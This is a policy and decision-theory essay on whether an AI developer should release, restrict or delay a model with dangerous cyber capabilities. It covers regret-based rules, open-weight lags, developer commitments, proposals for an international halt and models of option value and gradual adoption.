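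Suppose inspectors give a few months' warning, so that a party that holds back while the other releases loses 2.5 points instead of 5. The largest regret from holding back falls to 0.5, below the 1 from releasing, so holding back is now the minimax-regret choice. An expected-value maximiser will now hold back if the chance that the other will do so is above one in three, down from three in four.

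Maximin still selects release, because the worst payoff from holding back (−2.5) is lower than the worst payoff from releasing (−2). It would switch only if verification raised the payoff from holding back alone above −2, and at that point holding back would be the better choice whatever the other developer did. A smaller improvement wouldn't change the choice of a developer that follows maximin, which makes it hard to reach an agreement with one.

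### The developer's loss and the public's

Much of a developer's −5 from holding back alone may be revenue that goes to its rival. The developer's shareholders bear that loss, but the public loses nothing when customers buy the same service from a different company. The public also bears harms that neither developer pays for.

Suppose the public loses nothing if both developers hold back, 20 points if one releases and 25 if both do. The public is better off if a developer holds back, whatever the other does, because even a second release adds 5 points of harm. A developer would therefore hold back if it minimised the public's largest regret, but it would release if it minimised its own largest regret.

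Minimax regret can favour holding back even if a developer is right that it is more careful than its rival and that the public is safer if its model is available too. Suppose the public loses 30 points if only the careless rival releases and 25 if both do. Holding back then has a possible regret of 5, while releasing has a possible regret of 20, in case the rival would have held back. The rule would favour releasing only if the careful developer's model reduced the harm from a careless release by more than 20 points. It does so in the AI table, where the gap between Delay and Release in the rival column is 70.

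A government that relies on a developer's account of the losses from delay should ask how much of those losses are the developer's lost sales.

### How long a lead lasts

The value of holding back depends on how soon someone else offers the same capability without restrictions. Open-weight models matter most because anyone can remove their safeguards.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. For each day, its researchers took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model wasn't significantly better on an index that combines many benchmarks. When they required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher than the closed model's, the lag grew to six months. Their earlier estimate, for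 January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking ability in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack, which AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considered the second comparison weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations than short tasks.

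Other estimates vary:

- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind overall when CAISI tested it in April 2026.
- According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), that model's general ability matched a closed model released six months earlier, and its cyber ability matched one released four months earlier.
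- In October, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gave that range for the newer GLM-5.3.
- In December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and another new open model, Amazon Ergo, 177 days behind.

The figures don't show a clear trend, partly because they come from different tests. They probably understate the lag, for two reasons. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers aim harder at the public ones. On an unpublished programming test run by CAISI, GLM-5.2 did much worse than a closed model it had supposedly overtaken. The lags also run from the closed model's release date, and its developer may have had the capability for some time before that.

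But an open model can be dangerous without matching the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 took Firefox security fixes that had been published but hadn't yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. In November, the testing company Vals tested how well models could break into simulated corporate networks. OpenAI's restricted model met about 81% of the goals and an open DeepSeek model met 73%, as Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reported, citing WIRED. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model.

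Rivals with closed models can be much closer behind than those with open ones. Two of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has seen came in April 2026, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI released its model 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But a closed rival can keep safeguards on its model, so it can match the capability without giving it to everybody.

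### What a few months can buy

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. Suppose defenders need six months with a model to fix the flaws it can find, and an equally capable open model will appear in four months. If the company releases its model to everyone now, attackers can use it for six months while some of the flaws are still unfixed, compared with two months if the company gives it only to defenders and attackers have to wait for the open model.

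If the company gives the model to nobody, defenders gain nothing from the four months unless the company itself uses the time to find and report flaws. So for a security tool, a short lag mainly favors Restrict. A full Delay makes more sense when the company needs the time for something it can do alone, such as improving the model's safeguards.

Some evidence suggests that defenders use a head start. A post that Mediafax reproduces describes a paper on 13 large American firms that got early access to Mythos Preview. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected when compared with 267 Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic doesn't allow to use the model, but only about 40% more when compared with 26 large firms outside China. Anthropic chose the 13 firms, which may have been unusually good at security, and the paper counts flaws disclosed, not attacks prevented.

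The Firefox study also points to a risk in publishing many fixes at once. Each fix shows attackers where a flaw was, which could help them if users are slow to install updates. A head start therefore protects users only if they install the updates before attackers can get a capable open model.

### The case for holding back alone

The measured lags of a few months come from a period when leading companies mostly released their models promptly, so rivals could learn by studying those models or training on their outputs. If the leader withheld its model, rivals might need longer to catch up, and they might not know that the capability was possible.

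Holding back may also change what the rival does. In the assurance game, if a developer visibly holds back first, its rival gets 3 for holding back too and 2 for releasing. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 60% chance that the rival will hold back. Holding back in secret would then have an expected payoff of −0.2, compared with 0.4 for releasing. But if a public announcement raised the chance to 80%, the expected payoff of holding back would rise to 1.4.

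Any developer can use the excuse that somebody else will release. If they all believe it, a dangerous model may come out that each of them would have withheld if the others had too, and none of them will find out that the others were willing to wait.

A company also gives up much less by withholding a finished model than by stopping research. It can keep training better models and maintain its technical lead, and it loses mainly revenue. The prospect of a rival overtaking it in six months is a weak reason to cause a harm today that would be catastrophic whoever caused it. Six months is also long enough for the company to learn something or for a government to act.

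### The case against holding back alone

This assumes that the rival would rather hold back too. If it prefers to release first, it learns from a public pause only that it can. The company that paused then loses customers and money, and therefore some of its influence over rules and industry habits, while the public gets the dangerous capability from a developer that cares less about safety.

A company can also use up its lead. If it pauses for four months over a moderately dangerous model while its rivals keep training, it may have no lead left when a much more dangerous one arrives. This is a stronger objection to pausing development than to delaying a release. Bostrom's warning about badly designed pauses also applies here.

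Countries face the same difficulty. Scher and colleagues, who want a global halt, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They think that if the United States and China both paused without global enforcement, the pause would last longer, but the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Whether a company should hold back alone depends on its rival's preferences and on what the company would do with the time. The case for doing so is strongest when the company is well ahead, can show publicly that it is holding back, and has a specific job to finish before it releases the model. It is weakest when an open model with nearly the same ability already exists.

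### What developers have promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This follows from the arguments against holding back alone, but it means the policy offers the least protection when the race is closest. If two developers with the same policy are level, neither has a lead, so neither pauses. A promise to pause if the other developer also pauses would work better in the assurance game, because two developers that made that promise and could check each other's compliance would both hold back.

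OpenAI added a related clause when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under the clause, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The reasoning matches the rival column of the AI table, where a release does less additional damage because attackers already have the tool. The danger is that with each such release, other developers lower their safeguards toward those of the least careful developer.

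In 2026 there were also calls for developers to slow down together, including a July letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for other companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the aim and promised to match that commitment, and Musk endorsed the essay. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

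Outside evaluators could provide the assurance that the two-developer game lacks, if they were free to report what they saw to rivals or to a government. But developers can promise to admit evaluators without promising to hold anything back, and if even one large developer doesn't take part, the others may doubt that restraint is worthwhile.

### Governments and a negotiated halt

In late September President Trump said that the US wouldn't slow AI development. Officials had just announced a dialogue with China about advanced AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The channel could reduce the chance that one country mistakes an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either country builds or releases.

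American oversight also leaves out some rivals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk covered certain closed models but not, so far, open ones. A company that submits to a review therefore gets no assurance about the open models that will soon compete with its own.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that considers extinction the likely result of building superintelligence soon, want a much stronger arrangement. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compared four possible futures and gave their own ratings of the risks in each:

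| | Loss of control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government project to win the race | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are judgements by people who already favoured a halt, and someone who expected safety research to succeed would rate the first column differently. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a halt would be difficult to implement, would delay AI's benefits and isn't a complete strategy. They suggest first building an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to stop AI development if governments later agree that it's necessary. Someone who rejects MIRI's forecast could still support that step to keep a later halt possible.

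Scher and colleagues describe one form the halt could take. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations. Officials would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The limit is low by present standards. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations.

Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, so the coalition would track them. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 high-end H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. The coalition would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make cheating harder to detect.

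This is an attempt to solve the assurance game between countries. The United States and China wouldn't have to trust each other, because each could run its own checks, and inspections would ideally reveal a secret project long before it produced anything. But better algorithms let developers get more from the same computing power, so the limits would protect less over time. Scher and colleagues accept that inspections could leak secrets, that the United States would lose its lead, and that the agreement would create some risk of authoritarian control. They think these drawbacks are smaller than those of a race. They also think the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

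Some supporters of a pause would rather trigger it by dangerous test results than by the amount of computing used. Researchers could then study more capable models before the pause began, and fewer people would have to give up something they already had. But a country might hide its results or stop looking for dangerous abilities, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can check whether someone tested a model honestly.

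A limit on training also wouldn't solve the original company's problem. The company has already built its model, and an agreement that stopped everyone from building a better one wouldn't determine who should get to use the existing one.

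## Whether a choice can be undone and what waiting teaches

The company that has already built its model can restrict access this year and still open the model to everyone next year, but once it publishes the weights, it can't go back to restricting access. The AI table leaves out this difference because each option in it is a choice for the whole future.

Suppose the company puts the chance of danger at 30%. Release then has an expected value of 40 and Restrict 30, so a company maximizing expected value would release. But it could also restrict access first, watch how the model affects attackers and defenders, and then either expand access or withdraw the model. Suppose this first stage reveals whether the capability is dangerous. The plan might be worth 90 if the capability is harmless, since full access starts late, and −25 if it is dangerous, since the company withdraws the model before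 the harm reaches 40.

| | Harmless | Dangerous | Expected value at 30% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | −100 | 40 | 90 |
| Restrict for good | 60 | −40 | 30 | 40 |
| Delay for good | 0 | −10 | −3 | 100 |
| Restrict, then decide | 90 | −25 | 55.5 | 15 |

Expected value and minimax regret now both favour restricting first. Maximin still selects Delay, because −10 is better than −25. Restricting first has the highest expected value when the chance of danger is between about 12% and 86%, a much wider range than the 40% to 67% where permanent restriction was best. Two advisers who put the chance of danger at 35% and 45% would now both restrict first by expected value, so they no longer have to settle their disagreement.

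### Option value

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why an irreversible choice should require a stronger case. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area. A planner who leaves it alone this year can still build on it next year, but can't restore it after building. If the planner expects to learn more about what the area is worth, leaving it alone has extra value because the planner can act on the new information. This is true even if the planner isn't averse to risk. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages, as if they would never learn anything more, choose the irreversible option too often.

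In the table above, restricting access permanently is worth 30, and restricting it with the freedom to change the decision later is worth 55.5. The option value is the difference, 25.5. It would be zero if the company had to stick to its first choice, or if nothing it could learn would change that choice.

Sunstein built a version of the precautionary principle on this idea in 2006. He argued that when a harm is irreversible and people expect to learn more about it, they should be willing to pay extra to keep their options open, much as an investor pays for the right to buy shares later. Winter and Bullock make a similar case for building up governments' ability to regulate AI. But Sunstein also warned that precautions can be irreversible too. For example, a country that spends heavily on cutting emissions can't get that money back if warming turns out to be mild.

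### When restricting first doesn't work

The plan's 55.5 points depend on the first stage revealing whether the model is dangerous. Vetted security teams are among the people least likely to attack a hospital, so a first stage without incident may show only that the company vetted them well. Suppose the company expands access unless it sees signs of danger, which a dangerous model produces with probability q. If a dangerous model produces none, the company expands access and loses the full 100.

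The plan's expected value is then 33 + 22.5q, which exceeds that of immediate release if q is above about 31%. Its largest regret is the greater of 90 − 75q and 10, which is below the 40 from permanent restriction only if q is above two-thirds. If the first stage has an even chance of exposing a dangerous model, the plan is therefore the best option by expected value, but permanent restriction is the best by minimax regret.

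The harm may also come before anyone detects it. If one early user can cause the whole disaster, the plan loses 100 in the dangerous scenario, just as Release does, and brings less benefit in the harmless one. Its expected value falls to 33, below the 40 for immediate release. The same condition made staged access useless for limiting regret.

Waiting can also do harm that nobody can undo. The 10 points that the plan gives up in the harmless scenario might be revenue that arrives a few months late, but for a medical model they might be patients who die before their doctors can use it. If waiting loses more than about 32 points in the harmless scenario, immediate release again has the higher expected value. Bostrom's timing model also depends on the losses from waiting, because people in it die every year that society postpones a launch.

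### Gradual adoption

Economists have studied this trade-off for whole economies. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly society should adopt a technology such as generative AI when it might lead to a disaster. They make these assumptions:

- Each sector can use an old technology or a new one, and the new one's productivity grows faster.
- There is some chance that the new technology will cause a disaster, at an unknown time. The damage is proportional to the technology's productivity.
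- When the disaster happens, some sectors can't switch back. Schools that have come to depend on chatbots, for example, might be unable to give them up even after it became clear that they harmed learning.
- Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that none is coming. This happens at the same speed however many sectors use the technology.

Under these assumptions, a sector should adopt the technology when the extra output this year is greater than:

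chance of a disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × loss from being stuck

The loss from being stuck with the new technology is everything the old one would have produced from then on, plus any damage that exceeds the new one's output. The least dangerous sectors should therefore adopt first, and others should follow as the fear of disaster fades and the productivity gap grows. Adoption typically starts slowly and then speeds up.

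Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and, if one is, an average wait of 20 years before it happens. They assume that half the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it, and that yearly damages would range from one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls from 20% to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, every sector should have adopted the new one after about 40 years. If the new one grows by 3.8% instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

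A better technology should spread more slowly because being stuck with it does more damage. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4% a year, so damage that grows by 2.6% a year adds up to about 71 times the first year's damage, and damage that grows by 3.8% adds up to 500 times. Postponing the benefits does comparatively little harm, because most of them lie far in the future anyway. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

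These waiting times shouldn't guide policy directly. The jump from 71 to 500 happens because 3.8% is so close to the discount rate, and a slightly different discount rate would change the size of the jump a lot. The example also starts with the two technologies equally productive, so nobody gains by switching in the first year. Applying the rule to these numbers gives even the safest sector a wait of about 18 years if the new technology grows by 2.6%, and about 9 if it grows by 3.8%. By contrast, a model that could already help hospitals find their software flaws would offer gains from the start.

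The argument about private companies depends less on the numbers. A firm that bears only part of the damage will adopt too early, and firms may also adopt in the wrong order. Disinformation made with AI could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, so the platform might be among the first adopters when it should be among the last. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax set separately for each sector would correct this. A single tax rate can slow adoption but can't change the order. If separate taxes are impractical, a government can let low-risk sectors decide when to adopt and bar the others from adopting until a set date.

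### Learning that requires use

The economist Joshua Gans disputes the assumption that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he assumes that harm comes to light only through use. In his two-period model, a planner first chooses how widely to adopt AI. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out equals the share adopted. The planner then chooses again.

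Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4, and that both periods count equally. A planner who couldn't learn anything would adopt AI only if the chance of harm was below 25%. If the planner can learn and can reverse the choice, full adoption is worthwhile up to 40%. At 35%, for example, the first period has an expected loss of 0.4, but there is a 65% chance that AI proves harmless and brings a benefit of 1 in the second period. That is worth 0.65, so the planner comes out ahead. (The manuscript's general formula gives a higher cut-off, apparently because of a sign error. The 40% follows from its payoffs.)

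If the planner can't reverse adoption, the chance to learn can either lower or raise the best level of adoption in the first period. With the same payoffs and a 20% chance of harm, the planner should adopt two-thirds of the way, although full adoption would be best without learning. At 27%, the planner should adopt a little under half, although without learning it would be best to adopt nothing. Above about 29%, the planner should adopt nothing with or without learning, so in this example the argument for using an irreversible technology to learn about it applies only to a narrow range of beliefs.

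Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which researchers can discover harm without anyone adopting the technology. The table shows how each kind of learning changes the best rate of adoption in the first period. An optimist here is a planner who would adopt AI without learning anything more, and a pessimist is one who wouldn't.

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
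| Learning through use | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
| Lab learning | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

Acemoglu and Lensman describe the lower right cell. They defend their assumption by pointing out that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widespread. They also accept that early adoption might help people learn or might increase the risk, and they suggest studying trials in a few sectors. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which dangers people can discover in a laboratory.

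Gans thinks lab tests work well when lab conditions resemble those outside, as they often do for drugs and building materials. They work less well when the harm depends on how people respond. For example, a chatbot might demotivate students at first but later give them better individual teaching, and a short trial would show only the first effect.

Both kinds of learning matter in the running example. The company can find out whether the model finds software flaws by testing it without giving anyone access, as OpenAI did with Astra. But those tests can't show whether hospitals will install the fixes before criminals exploit the flaws. A company that delays until it knows could wait forever, which is a strong argument for restricted access over complete delay.

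Acemoglu signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. A guest feature in Business & Finance noted that no discernible pause followed. His model with Lensman doesn't directly support the call for a pause, because it concerns how quickly people should adopt a technology, not how quickly developers should train it.

### Publishing the weights

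Open weights are the clearest case of a release that nobody can undo. In the earlier example, publishing was worth 180 if the capability was harmless and −300 if it was dangerous, and it had the higher expected value if the chance of danger was below about 29%. Suppose the company can instead restrict access, learn whether the capability is harmless, and publish only if it is, for payoffs of 170 if harmless and −25 if dangerous. Publishing at once then has the higher expected value only if the chance of danger is below about 3.5%.

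That calculation assumes that restricted use reveals how dangerous the published weights would be. It may not, because people can retrain a published model and remove its safeguards, and watching customers use the original on the company's servers doesn't show what an altered copy could do.

Before releasing the two gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make them. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, and it had postponed the launch in July to run more safety tests. Its researchers acted as a skilled attacker with plenty of computing power and retrained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The retrained model still fell short of OpenAI's High threshold in both areas and did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already offered. In biology, it may have been slightly ahead of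 existing open models.

This was a sensible test because it examined what attackers could turn the model into, not just the version OpenAI published. But it used the methods of 2025, and copies of the model will still be available when better methods exist. Judging each new model against existing open ones can also let small increases in capability add up to a large one without any single release looking dangerous.

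In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that advises the US president, concluded that the evidence at the time didn't justify restricting open-weight models, but it didn't rule out restrictions on future ones. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and build up its ability to respond. US policy has since become more favourable to open models, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to publish them.

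Monitoring preserves the government's option to restrict the next model, but not the one a developer has just published. It is a good policy if the danger grows gradually, so that officials can learn from each model before a much more dangerous one appears. If a single release could cause a catastrophe, officials would learn about the danger too late to restrict that model.

### Plans that a robust rule abandons

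Restricting first also requires the company to follow its plan when the evidence arrives, and a company that uses minimax regret may not want to.

Before the company runs the earlier test, which is wrong 10% of the time, planning to follow the result does well under minimax regret. If the result is "harmless", both scenarios are still possible and the company has no probabilities to revise, so it faces the original AI table again. Minimax regret now selects Restrict, and the company abandons its plan to release.

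Lim and Park call this dynamic inconsistency. A company that maximizes expected value avoids it, because it lowers its estimate of the danger after a "harmless" result and so still wants to do what it planned. A company that uses a range of probabilities, as in maxmin expected utility, can also reverse its plans. Lim and Park give the example of a drug regulator that publishes its conditions for approval and then rejects a drug that meets them.

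They suggest checking a plan by finding the probabilities that would make every step of it reasonable. In the AI example, the best plan under minimax regret is almost exactly the one above. It would suit someone who used expected value and put the initial chance of danger at about 18%, which would fall to about 2% after a "harmless" result. If the company would be uncomfortable acting on the 2%, it probably won't carry out the plan. Neither the 18% nor the 40% that the rule implied without the test is an estimate based on evidence.

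Lim and Park also propose rules for people who foresee what they will want later. The company would estimate how likely each test result is, which its experience with earlier models might allow, but it wouldn't have to give a probability of danger. It would decide how to respond to each result, perhaps by considering the worst case within a plausible range, and then work backwards to choose a plan. If the company finds that it would restrict the model whatever the result, it has no reason to run the test.

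The inconsistency could make a temporary restriction permanent. A company might promise to expand access after six quiet months, then find that Restrict is still the best choice under its rule because danger remains possible. It could name in advance the results that would commit it to expanding access, and let an outside body judge whether it had met them. But it might then have to expand access despite a new danger that nobody had thought to include.

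### When conditions change

Learning can also make a policy less safe if conditions change afterwards. In *Robust Control Under Stationary Ambiguity*, Mueller, Akkari and colleagues (August 2026) simulated an investor who repeatedly decides how much to put into an asset without knowing its average return. Assuming that the average never changed, they looked for the policy that minimised the largest regret compared with an investor who knew it. They proved that, over a long enough period, an investor following such a policy must spend most of the time investing almost as if they knew the average, and so must rely heavily on past observations.

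They then switched the average return from positive to negative partway through. The minimax-regret policy had specialised in the earlier conditions and failed to adapt. A policy designed for an average that drifts over time reduced its investment much faster after a switch like this, although it had earned less beforehand. Maximin never invested if an average return of zero was possible.

The failure comes from assuming that conditions are fixed, not from minimising regret. Mueller and colleagues found the same weakness in policies that maximised average results under that assumption. They also found, in the related problem of protecting a bank against swings in share prices, that ordinary testing could miss it. In simulations where conditions changed occasionally, policies trained for fixed and for changing conditions had almost the same losses, 10.19 and 10.15. Under the change that produced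 the largest gap between them, the losses were 16.42 and 14.94.

These were financial simulations, so they don't show how a minimax-regret policy would perform for AI releases. But assuming that conditions are fixed would be risky for AI releases too. A model that attackers ignored for a year could become much more useful to them when someone publishes a tool that works well with it. A company that expands access after a successful trial therefore needs to keep looking for misuse and give recent evidence more weight than older evidence.

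### Evidence that a delay is buying safety

A delay can reduce the harm that a later release would do. Suppose waiting loses 10 points if the capability is harmless, an immediate dangerous release loses 100, and the company will release the model after the delay in any case. At a 30% chance of danger, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the loss from a dangerous release to below about 77. At a 10% chance, it would have to reduce that loss to below 10.

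To show progress on a security tool, the company should count the flaws that users have fixed, not just the ones it has found. It could also compare break-ins at organisations that had early access with break-ins at similar ones that didn't. To show progress on safeguards, it could test the same model before and after the delay, using tricks that its developers haven't seen. OpenAI's figures for the cyber requests that Astra refused are weaker evidence because they compare two different models and come from tests that used known tricks.

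A delay can also help by revealing something that changes the decision, but finding nothing isn't always informative. Suppose the company thinks there is a 30% chance that its model is dangerous. If six months of testing would expose a dangerous model 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 4%. If the testing would expose it only 10% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 28%. Before testing, the company should therefore estimate how likely its tests are to find a real danger, and say which results would lead it to release, restrict or keep waiting.

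Some of this progress would have happened without the delay. If vetted defenders could have fixed the same flaws under restricted access, withholding the model from them added no safety. The company should also keep a record of losses from the delay, including attacks through flaws the model could have found, because these losses can keep growing even when the safety work has stalled.
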